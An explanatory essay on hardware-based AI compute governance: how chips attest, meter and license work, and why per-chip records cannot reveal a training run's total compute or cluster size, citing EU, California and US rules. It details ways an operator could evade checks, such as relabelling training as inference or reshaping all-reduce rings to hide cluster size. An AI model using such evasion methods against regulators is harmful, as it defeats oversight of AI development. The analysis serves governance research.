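# Why per-chip guarantees do not add up to limits on AI computing clusters

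## AI chips, clusters and the limits that laws set on computation

Hardware-based AI governance is a family of proposals for enforcing rules about AI through the processors that train and run it. These processors, called AI chips, are built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, and the best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. People can copy code and model files easily and leave little trace, but AI chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from a few factories. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that governments could verify limits on AI training because the chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them.

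Many of the proposals start with a single chip, which might prove its identity, count its own operations, or stop working when its licence expires. A per-chip guarantee is a claim about one chip that can be enforced on that chip. Governments have mostly written cluster-level limits, which apply to larger quantities such as the total computation used for a model or the number of chips working together. Per-chip guarantees do not by themselves create cluster-level limits, and the first difficulty is how the machines are connected.

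### From chip to data center

Policy papers often use one Nvidia chip, the H100, as their unit of measure. It has 80 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A server is a box that holds several of these chips, commonly eight, along with ordinary processors and network cards. A rack is a cabinet of servers. A data center is a building or campus full of racks, with the power and cooling to run them.

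A cluster is any set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one job. Unlike a chip, it has no fixed physical size. Two servers can form a cluster, and so can an entire data center. One data center may also house several clusters that exchange no data with each other.

Links between chips get slower with distance. Inside an H100 server, Nvidia's NVLink connections can carry about 3,600 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in each direction for each chip. Data bound for another server leaves through a network card and passes through one or more switches, typically at 400 Gbit/s per chip, a ninth of the NVLink rate. Newer designs extend the fast links to more chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack this way, so the rack behaves much like a single large server. Traffic between data centers runs over long-distance fibre, where many machines share the capacity and each 1,000 kilometres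 adds about five milliseconds of delay.

### How one training run spreads over many chips

A training run is the whole computation that produces a model's weights (or parameters), the adjustable numbers that determine what the model does. In each step of the run, the model processes a batch of data and the software measures how wrong the predictions were. The software then works backwards to find a gradient, the direction and amount by which each weight should change, and updates the weights before starting the next step.

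Developers use many chips to train large models faster and to get enough memory. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weight, its gradient and some running averages. At that rate, an H100 fills up at around five billion parameters, before it has stored any intermediate results. Large models have hundreds of times as many parameters.

Engineers divide the work in several ways:

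- **By data.** Each chip, or each group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of the step the groups average their gradients, so that every copy makes the same update.
- **By layer.** A neural network is a stack of layers. One group of chips holds the bottom layers, the next group holds the layers above, and so on up. Results pass up the stack and gradients pass back down. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism.
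- **Within layers.** Several chips share a single matrix multiplication, each computing a part of it. They have to combine their parts before the next operation can start, which happens several times per layer in every step. This method (tensor parallelism) needs the fastest links, and engineers usually keep it inside a server or rack.

Large runs combine all of these methods. Exchanging results makes the work a single run. If groups that split the data stopped averaging their gradients, their copies would drift apart and the owner would have several weaker models. The computation would halt if chips that share a layer stopped exchanging results.

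Link speeds appear in legal texts because of the volume of data that chips must exchange during training. The gradients of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, take up 140 gigabytes. Sending one copy takes about 0.3 seconds over a single NVLink-speed connection, 2.8 seconds at 400 Gbit/s, and 45 seconds at 25 Gbit/s. Real clusters send the data over many links at once and keep computing during the transfer, so these figures don't estimate actual delay, but the ratios between them hold. A training step may last only seconds, so a slow link can leave expensive chips idle most of the time. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips work separately for many steps between exchanges, is meant to avoid this.

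### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. A count of FLOP measures how much computation was done, while FLOP per second measures speed. The laws below use both measures, which are easy to confuse, partly because older texts write "FLOPS" for both.

For large language models of the standard kind there is a simple estimate of the total:

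C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or fragment of a word). The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N has to be the number of active parameters.

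The guidelines also allow a second method, based on hardware use. A provider multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed the chips achieved. For a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Providers may use either method, or another, so long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%.

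By the hardware formula, one H100 running at half its peak speed would take about 640 years to reach a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand of them would take a little over three weeks.

Texts differ in how they count operations. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Scher and colleagues would use either the raw count or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. These methods seldom differ by more than a factor of two or four, which is small compared with the tenfold steps between the thresholds but could matter to a developer just under one.

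### What the laws and proposals say

Most of these rules are limits only in a loose sense. The European and American ones do not forbid training a model above the computation threshold, but doing so brings duties, mainly to report and to manage risk.

The European Union sets its threshold in Article 51 of its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. That puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must then notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide whether something counts as a general-purpose model. The 10^25 FLOP threshold creates only a presumption,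 and the Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threshold may be outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments.

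California's threshold is ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the act defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, says developers' obligations include meeting transparency requirements, reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

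At the federal level the United States has had a threshold and lost it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also had a separate test for clusters, whose owners had to report their existence, location and total computing power whether or not they were training anything. A cluster fell under the order if it met three conditions together:

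- its machines stood in a single data center;
- data-center networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively", so that if A links to B and B links to C, all three belong to one cluster;
- its theoretical maximum speed was 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

That speed corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate. The order did not specify a number format, and counting 8-bit operations instead would halve the number of chips. At half of its peak speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold for models in a little over three weeks, so the two thresholds were roughly similar in scale.

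In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out the order, but changed the cluster test. The proposed text (Federal Register, 2024) raises the link speed threshold to over 300 Gbit/s, which excludes clusters with slower networks. It also drops the requirement of a single data center, which brings in clusters that stretch across several buildings if the lines between them are fast enough. This second change fits the forecast in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) that advances in distributed training will let many data centers act as one. The proposed rule also applied the 10^26 figure to a training run rather than to a model, as the order had. The Bureau guessed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

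President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre outlines a scheme in which a US agency would register every training run above an estimated 10^25 FLOP by companies operating in the country. He notes that the order had a slightly weaker version of this requirement, starting at 10^26 FLOP. His scheme would also set a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on training and a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model, neither of which was in the order.

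The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is far stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at 10^23 for further training of an existing model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly downloadable models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP by the paper's estimates, so the ban would have prohibited both.

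The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, where one H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. A set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total would also exceed the limit, whatever its speed. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, a third in the same building would exceed it, and a single GB200 NVL72 is well over it. The treaty defines "together" broadly, counting chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to share workloads. An owner would have to avoid all three conditions to fall outside this definition, whereas failing to meet any one condition was enough to fall outside the executive order's cluster test.

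The training thresholds help explain the figure of 16. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s, running at half of peak speed, would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach the ban at 10^24. That margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well.

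| Rule | Threshold | Applies to | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | over 10^25 FLOP | a model | in force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | over 10^26 operations | a model | took effect January 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | over 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | a model | revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second, links over 100 Gbit/s, one data center | a cluster | revoked January 2025 |
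| Commerce Department rule | over 10^26 operations | a training run | proposed 2024, under the revoked order |
| Commerce Department rule | over 10^20 operations per second, links over 300 Gbit/s | a cluster | proposed 2024, under the revoked order |
| Scher and colleagues | banned over 10^24 FLOP, monitored over 10^22 | a training run | proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | over 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | a cluster | proposal |

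The third column contains models, training runs and clusters. None of the rules takes the single chip as its unit.

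## What a single chip can measure and enforce

A meter or licence on a chip does little if the owner can load software that ignores it. Designs for per-chip guarantees therefore start by controlling the software that boots the chip, then add proof, counting and licensing.

### Secure boot and attestation

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip's internal controllers, and secure boot checks it at start-up using digital signatures. A manufacturer signs a file with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the manufacturer signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this process on two generations of Nvidia's data-center chips, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell (which includes the GB200). A fixed component on the chip, called the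 root of trust, first verifies a key that Nvidia fused into the GPU and then verifies the firmware. The GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset.

Old firmware with a known flaw also carries a valid signature. Rollback protection blocks it by enforcing a minimum version number that can only increase. Nvidia does not support downgrading a Hopper server from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*.

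Attestation lets a remote verifier find out what the chip has loaded. The verifier first sends a random number, called a nonce, so that the owner cannot answer with an old report. The chip then gathers its measurements, which are mostly hashes, short fingerprints of firmware or settings that change if a single bit of the original changes. It signs the measurements and the nonce with its own private key. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* explains that in GB200 switch systems, only the attesting device can use that key, and Nvidia supplies the certificate that authenticates it. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, describe an Nvidia service that performs these checks for GPUs and returns a signed result.

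Attestation gives the verifier fairly little information. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 entries for each GPU in version 3.0 of the format, and most record only whether some certificate or reference file passed its checks. The others give the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, and whether the nonce and the measurements match. One optional entry lists the GPU's links to NVSwitches, the switch chips that join GPUs at NVLink speed. No entry gives the number of operations, the hours of use or the program that ran. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* confirms that the newer chips produce the same claims.

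A mismatch does not prove tampering. Nvidia warns in an advisory on Hopper GPUs that a routine repair, which permanently switches off a faulty memory channel, changes the measurements and makes attestation fail under older drivers.

Measurements that match the reference values can also mislead. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the measurements describe the state at launch. An attacker who later takes over the operating system could change programs or settings without altering the measurements. She considers the origin of the keys harder to accept, because whoever can certify a chip key could in principle produce valid reports for any software without owning the chip. Relying on reports from an Nvidia GPU therefore means trusting Nvidia, which signs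 the firmware, certifies the keys and supplies the reference values.

### Where the protection stops

Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor where even the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs. The H100 has one. According to Alibaba Cloud, which rents out such machines, data is encrypted as it travels between the GPU and the main processor, and a firewall stops other GPUs from reading the chip's memory directly.

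Cloud customers wanted trusted execution environments (TEEs) to keep their data private, but a TEE protects data only until it leaves the chip. Gloria Z gives the example of a person who runs an AI assistant inside a TEE and uses attestation to confirm that it is running exactly the software they chose. The assistant sends its prompts to a language model on another company's servers, so that company can read them. The hardware has worked correctly, because the program was written to send data out and the TEE ran it as written.

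Gloria Z notes that frontier models are too large for a single TEE, just as they are too large for a single chip's memory.

Vendors have begun to extend the protected area across several chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper already covered multi-GPU modes for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, and Nvidia's *Attestation Examples* includes instructions for both. Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is therefore out of date in calling the lack of multi-GPU support the central limitation of Nvidia's design. Intel offers a service in which one request covers up to eight GPUs and returns an overall result with details for each device. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also covers attestation for its NVLink 6 switches and several of its network cards. However, eight GPUs make up one server, and a frontier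 training run uses thousands of GPUs.

An attestation can describe a single virtual machine, which is one of several isolated software environments on the same hardware. Gloria Z observes that the operator could run a different model without monitoring in a second virtual machine, and the first one's attestation would still be valid.

### Metering

Attestation shows what a chip loaded, and metering would also record how much work it did. AI chips already have performance counters, which engineers use to find bottlenecks, for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, among other things. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the user can reset them. A meter for governance must be outside the user's control and keep its value when the power goes off.

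Keeping a count through a power loss is difficult. Flash memory holds data without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip can't save the count there after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving it at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a small store of electricity that lets the chip write one last value when power fails. For rare events, the chip could burn a tiny fuse each time, which is hard to undo.

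It is less obvious what to count. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a list of candidates from work by Gabriel Kulp and others at the research institute RAND. Each candidate has its own blind spot:

| Quantity | What it follows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | high-accuracy matrix arithmetic | work done in integer arithmetic |
| Integer operations | high-speed matrix arithmetic | work done in floating point |
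| Clock cycles | how long the chip has been running | how much it did in each cycle |
| Energy | how hard the hardware worked | operations per joule, which vary with the chip and number format |
| Memory traffic | movement of weights, intermediate results and training data | repeated work on data already inside the processor |
| Traffic over NVLink or to the main processor | exchange with other devices | work that needs no exchange |

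*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) uses clock cycles to measure chip use. Every AI chip can count them, they closely track hours of use, and a chip probably has several clocks whose readings the firmware could compare to catch tampering. An H100 at its peak speed performs roughly 540,000 16-bit operations per cycle, so multiplying the cycles by that number gives the most work it could have done in that format. The actual work may be lower, because a chip that spends half its time waiting for the network uses as many cycles as a busy one. Cycles are still a reasonable basis for a cap, since they never understate the work if the regulator assumes the fastest number format. They are a poor basis for reporting, because a company that uses the European Commission's hardware method needs to know utilisation, which a cycle count doesn't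 include.

Counting operations directly is closer to what the laws require, but the meter has to cover every arithmetic unit and number format. Several meters together would be harder to evade, and a large difference between their readings could itself be a warning.

Detailed metering also conflicts with privacy because the counts can leak secrets about the data a chip is processing. Gloria Z cites an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs) that extracted such secrets through performance counters. A regulator would probably have to accept coarse totals.

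### Offline licensing

Offline licensing uses the chip's meter to enforce a limit. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024) describes a design with three parts: a licence that states how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The chip can check the licence by itself, so it needs no network connection.

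Petrie worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file with three pieces of information: the chip's unique ID, a licence number, and an allowance in clock cycles. It goes through the following cycle:

1. The owner collects the IDs of the chips and sends them to the regulator, by email if need be. The regulator decides whether this owner may use them, then signs a licence for each chip with its private key.
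2. When the chip starts, and again whenever an allowance runs out, the firmware looks for an unused licence in local memory. The chip ID has to match, the licence number has to be higher than any used before, the allowance has to be a sensible figure, and the signature has to fit the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If the licence passes, the firmware stores its number permanently and adds the allowance to the meter. The chip then works normally.
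4. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and goes back to looking for a licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computation until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 running at full speed would use these up in a little over six days, performing at most about 5 × 10^20 FLOP at 16 bits. The regulator can stop the chip only by declining to issue the next licence, so it has to wait until the current one runs out.

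Most of the security depends on step 3, because an owner who can erase the record of used licences can reuse one licence forever. The safest place for the record is a set of one-way fuses, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one fuse per licence, a hundred fuses would last less than two years with six-day licences. Longer licences would solve that, but a refusal would then take longer to take effect. Owners could also save up licences to prepare for a refusal. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that the regulator should ask for attested proof that the owner has used the old licences before it issues more. O'Gara and colleagues add that a reliable clock on the chip would allow expiry dates.

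The throttle can slow a chip without stopping it. Ansari reports that in the RAND design an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance, which for an H100 is still about 10 trillion operations per second. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring a licence only for particular actions, or for everything except a basic set of safe ones.

Firmware offers little protection against someone with the tools and plenty of time to tamper with the hardware. Petrie accepts that physical attacks on the meter, or on the mechanism that halts the chip, could succeed, but argues that they would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a sturdier design with thousands of separate security blocks spread across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. According to Ansari,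 each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors and controls some piece of essential circuitry, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

All of these designs depend on the signing key. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) separates a slow process, in which people decide whether to grant a licence, from a fast one, in which the chip counts down the allowance. Whoever holds the key has governing authority, since the hardware cannot judge whether an AI system has done harm. If the key leaks, anyone who obtains it can issue licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group.

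Petrie designed the scheme to switch chips on or off, mainly in support of export controls, and it suits that purpose well. A stolen or smuggled chip stops working because nobody will license it, whatever other chips are doing. But giving each chip a finite budget of FLOP doesn't ensure that training runs above a certain scale need renewed permission, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says it does. With a budget of 10^21 FLOP each, ten thousand chips could put 10^25 FLOP into one model before any of them needed a new licence. To limit the total, the issuer would have to add up the licences for all the chips, which it can't do on the chip.

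### What exists in 2026

Secure boot, rollback protection and attestation are commercial products. Metering and licensing for AI chips are not yet sold commercially, but products similar to both have been. Under Intel's On Demand scheme, customers bought licences to unlock functions of a processor they already had. Intel's documentation describes signed certificates for both the licence state and the meter, which is close to the record a regulator would want. Nvidia lets customers without a network connection install a licence from a local file, but the licence covers its software for sharing GPUs between virtual machines, and the GPU itself needs no licence.

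Ansari sorts the mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. On-chip metering and embedded off-switches are both at the third level, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Licensing built on existing TEEs could come in the near term, though a version that resists a determined state needs more research. Remote disablement is technically at the third level but politically speculative, since few governments would let a foreign power shut down their data centers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) likewise describes the enforcement mechanisms as mostly policy proposals.

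Progress has been slower than Petrie hoped. In 2024 he estimated that a proof of concept in firmware would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment within a year at best. He may have been right about the engineering, since Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features. But a manufacturer would have to choose to do it, or a government would have to require it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes that the US government reward companies by exempting chips with such features from new export restrictions.

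New hardware takes longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough chips have it. Counting from April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips will keep working in the meantime, including some that can't attest to anything.

### What the record contains

An AI chip with today's attestation can give a verifier a signed record of:

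- its model and unique identifier;
- the versions of its driver and firmware, and whether their measurements match the reference values;
- whether secure boot and debugging are on;
- the verifier's nonce, which shows that the report is fresh;
- optionally, its links to NVSwitches.

A secure meter would add a running total of operations, cycles, energy or data moved. Licensing would add the number of the last licence and the allowance that remains. Even this fuller record leaves out four things:

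- The purpose of the work. Training a model, answering users' questions and simulating the weather can all produce the same count of multiplications. Software can often guess the type of work from patterns in power use, network traffic and memory use. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, but mentions no systematic test against people trying to disguise it.
- The other chips taking part. A traffic meter gives the number of bytes that crossed a link. A list of neighbouring switches doesn't reveal which of the chips beyond them are working on the same job.
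- The origin of incoming data. A block of numbers may be text from a disk, gradients from a thousand other GPUs, or the weights of a model that somebody else spent 10^25 FLOP on last year. The chip processes them in the same way.
- The use made of outgoing data. The results may go to a customer, into an average with other chips' gradients, or onto a disk for a later training run in another country.

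## Why total compute and cluster size cannot be read from one chip

Total compute and cluster size depend on how chips work together. A chip can perform exactly the same operations in a small project as in a very large one, so even a more accurate meter on the chip would not show the project's total compute or cluster size.

Suppose a rule checks the record of one chip at a time and returns "pass" or "fail", and a company complies if all its chips pass. If each chip's record is the same in a legal situation as in an illegal one, the rule returns the same answers in both, so it either allows the illegal one or blocks the legal one.

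### One large run or a hundred small ones

An H100 that averages 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak speed, performs about 10^21 FLOP in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). In the same time, 10,000 of them perform about 10^25 FLOP in total.

The owner has divided the chips into 100 groups of 100. Each group holds a full copy of a model with 70 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter this takes up 1.1 terabytes, and the group has 8 terabytes of memory. The owner could use the groups in two ways:

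- **As one run.** All the groups train the same model, splitting the work by data and averaging their gradients. The model receives about 10^25 FLOP, which by the 6 × N × D formula is enough for 25 trillion tokens.
- **As 100 runs.** Each group trains a model of its own and never averages with the others. The owner might be comparing 100 mixtures of training data, or might be a cloud provider with 100 customers. Each model receives about 10^23 FLOP, enough for 250 billion tokens.

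Every chip's operation counter reads about 10^21 whether the chips train one model or a hundred. Averaging adds only about one addition per parameter in each step, while the rest of the step takes six operations per parameter for each of many thousands of tokens. The single model's training compute would be just over the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and each of the hundred models would use about a hundredth of that. A limit of 2 × 10^21 FLOP per chip would allow both projects, and a limit of 5 × 10^20 would stop both.

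Traffic meters are of limited help. A group of 100 chips already spans 13 eight-chip servers, so its chips use the network heavily whether or not the group averages with others. Averaging between groups sends extra data over the network, so the byte counts would probably differ, but no particular count shows that a chip is part of the large run.

Adding up all 10,000 operation counts doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since the total is 10^25 in both. That is the correct total for the building, but the law applies to the compute used for the model.

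An owner can take advantage of this. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, describe a developer who claims that its data center spends 80% of its computation on inference (running finished models for users) and 20% on training, when the whole facility is training one model. With the 10,000 chips above, the developer would report 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training instead of 10^25, and every chip's counter would be accurate. Petrie and Aarne think a cloud provider might detect this lie from the connections between servers if the training needs fast links. However, the developer could also describe the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs, one after another, and the connections would match that description.

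### The missing factor in the sum

The total for a training run can be written as a sum over chips and over time:

C(r) = Σ_i Σ_t w(i, t) × u(i, t, r)

Here C(r) is the computation used for run r, and w(i, t) is the number of operations that chip i performs during time interval t. The indicator u(i, t, r) is 1 if that work contributed to run r and 0 otherwise.

A secure meter on a chip measures w, the work the chip does, but nothing on the chip measures u, the share of that work that goes to a particular model. If the owner trains one model on all 10,000 chips for the month, u is 1 for every chip. If the owner trains 100 models on 100 chips each, u for any one model is 1 for 100 chips and 0 for the other 9,900. Each chip's w is the same in both cases.

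Sometimes u has no settled value when the chip does the work. A company might train ten versions of a model for a week, then continue with one and delete the rest. It might also leave a half-trained model on a disk for six months before resuming training, or average two models it had trained separately. Whether the deleted versions should count depends on how we define what belongs to a model. But even whether a piece of work ended up in the final weights depends on what people do after the chip has recorded the operations.

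Recording more than a count on each chip would not solve this. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that firmware interrupt each chip at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory, and store a hash of the copy. This is about as detailed as a local record can reasonably be. But a chip in a large run holds only one piece of the model, called a shard, and Shavit writes that a shard alone is useless to an inspector, who has neither the other shards nor any way to tell how many there are.

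Shavit's design therefore requires the owner to hand over a transcript of the training: the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. The inspector then checks whether that training would have produced the shard. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so it would probably be very hard to invent a different transcript that produces the same one. This makes the shard a good check on the transcript, but the inspector still needs the transcript to learn which work belonged to the run.

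### Cluster size and the ring

Cluster size is, if anything, harder to read from a single chip than total compute. The reason lies in how chips average their gradients.

Averaging requires an operation called all-reduce, which leaves every chip with the sum of the numbers that all the chips started with. The obvious method would be for each chip to send its gradient to all the others, but with thousands of chips that would be far too much data. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic of AI training, describe a common alternative called ring all-reduce. Each of N chips has a gradient of M bytes, cut into N equal pieces, and sends data only to the next chip in the ring:

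1. In every round, each chip passes one piece to its successor, which adds its own numbers to that piece. After N − 1 rounds, each chip has one piece that includes the contributions of all N chips.
2. The chips then pass these finished pieces around the ring. After another N − 1 rounds, every chip has the complete sum.

Each chip has sent 2(N − 1) pieces of M/N bytes, for a total of 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient.

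| Chips in the ring | Neighbours of each chip | Data sent by each chip, as a multiple of M | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.75 | 14 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.98 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.998 | 1,998 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.9998 | 19,998 |

A chip in a ring of 10,000 has the same number of neighbours as a chip in a ring of 100, and it sends only 1% more data. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) restates a theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan that in any all-reduce among N participants, at least one must send at least 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the data being reduced. The ring matches this minimum, so no method can do better on this measure, and each chip never sends more than twice the size of the gradient, however many chips take part.

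In principle, someone with exact figures could calculate the number of chips, N, from the number of bytes that one chip sent, V, using N = 2/(2 − V/M). A V/M ratio of 1.98 gives 100 chips, but a ratio only 1% higher gives 10,000. Avesani and colleagues put the overhead of traffic between servers, such as addresses and error handling, at a few percent in good conditions, which is more than the 1% that separates these two results. The inspector would also need the exact value of M, which depends on the owner's software, and the owner could add meaningless data to distort the calculation.

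The number of rounds is a better clue because it grows with the size of the ring. A message counter could easily distinguish the 198 rounds needed for 100 chips from the 19,998 needed for 10,000. But the owner can lower the count by arranging the chips differently. Suppose the 10,000 chips form 100 rings of 100. Each ring first adds up its gradients, leaving each chip with one piece of that ring's total. Chips holding the same piece in different rings then combine their results in a ring of their own, and finally the chips in each original ring share their pieces with one another. This takes 99 + 198 + 99 = 396 rounds, and each chip still sends exactly 1.9998 times M. Chips can also pass data up and down a tree, which according to Avesani and colleagues takes about 2 × log₂ N rounds. That is about 13 rounds for 100 chips and 27 for 10,000, with the same average traffic per chip as in a ring.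 The owner of a small cluster can also raise the count by splitting messages into smaller ones, so a high count does not prove that the cluster is large.

The software that runs these exchanges does have a figure for N. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses Nvidia's widely used communication library. In a ring, each GPU identifies only its predecessor and successor, but the operator must first define the group of GPUs that will communicate, and the library numbers them from 0 to n − 1. Firmware could perhaps record n. But n is the size of a group that the operator has defined, and one chip can belong to several groups. In the arrangement of 100 rings, each chip would belong to two groups of 100, and no group would include all 10,000 chips training the model.

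Listing each chip's neighbours by their unique identifiers does not solve the problem if a rule checks each chip's record separately. Suppose the rule has to allow every ring of 100 chips and forbid every ring of 10,000. Take any chip in a forbidden ring, along with its predecessor and successor. The same three chips could stand next to each other in a permitted ring, with 97 others filling the remaining places. The middle chip's record would list the same neighbours in both rings, so the rule has to pass it. The same is true of every chip in the forbidden ring, so the whole ring passes. A rule can avoid this only by also forbidding some small rings, for example by letting each chip communicate only with a list of approved partners.

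A stronger result holds for processors without names. *Distributed Algorithms 2020*, a set of course notes by Hirvonen and Suomela (2023), shows that identical processors running the same program without random choices cannot compute the length of their ring, however many messages they exchange. The proof compares rings of three and four processors with an imaginary ring of one, whose output feeds back into its own input. All the processors start in the same state and send the same message, so each receives the same message and moves to the same next state as the imaginary processor. This repeats in every round, so the rings of three and four must give the same answer. Random choices help only a little. *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, by Itai and Rodeh, shows that even with them, no program can guarantee both that it will finish and that its chance of error will stay below a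 fixed limit, unless the processors are given the ring's size in advance to within a factor of two.

These proofs do not carry over directly to AI chips, which are not anonymous. Itai and Rodeh point out that such problems become easier when processors have unique names. In a ring of named chips, one chip can send out a message with a counter, each of the others adds one, and the message comes back with the value of N. Chips can therefore measure cluster size together, though not separately. But the count is correct only if the message reaches every chip. The owner normally controls the software that forwards the messages, and could have it skip 9,900 of the chips. Designs in which chips securely record one another's work are meant to take that control away.

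### When caps on single chips do limit the total

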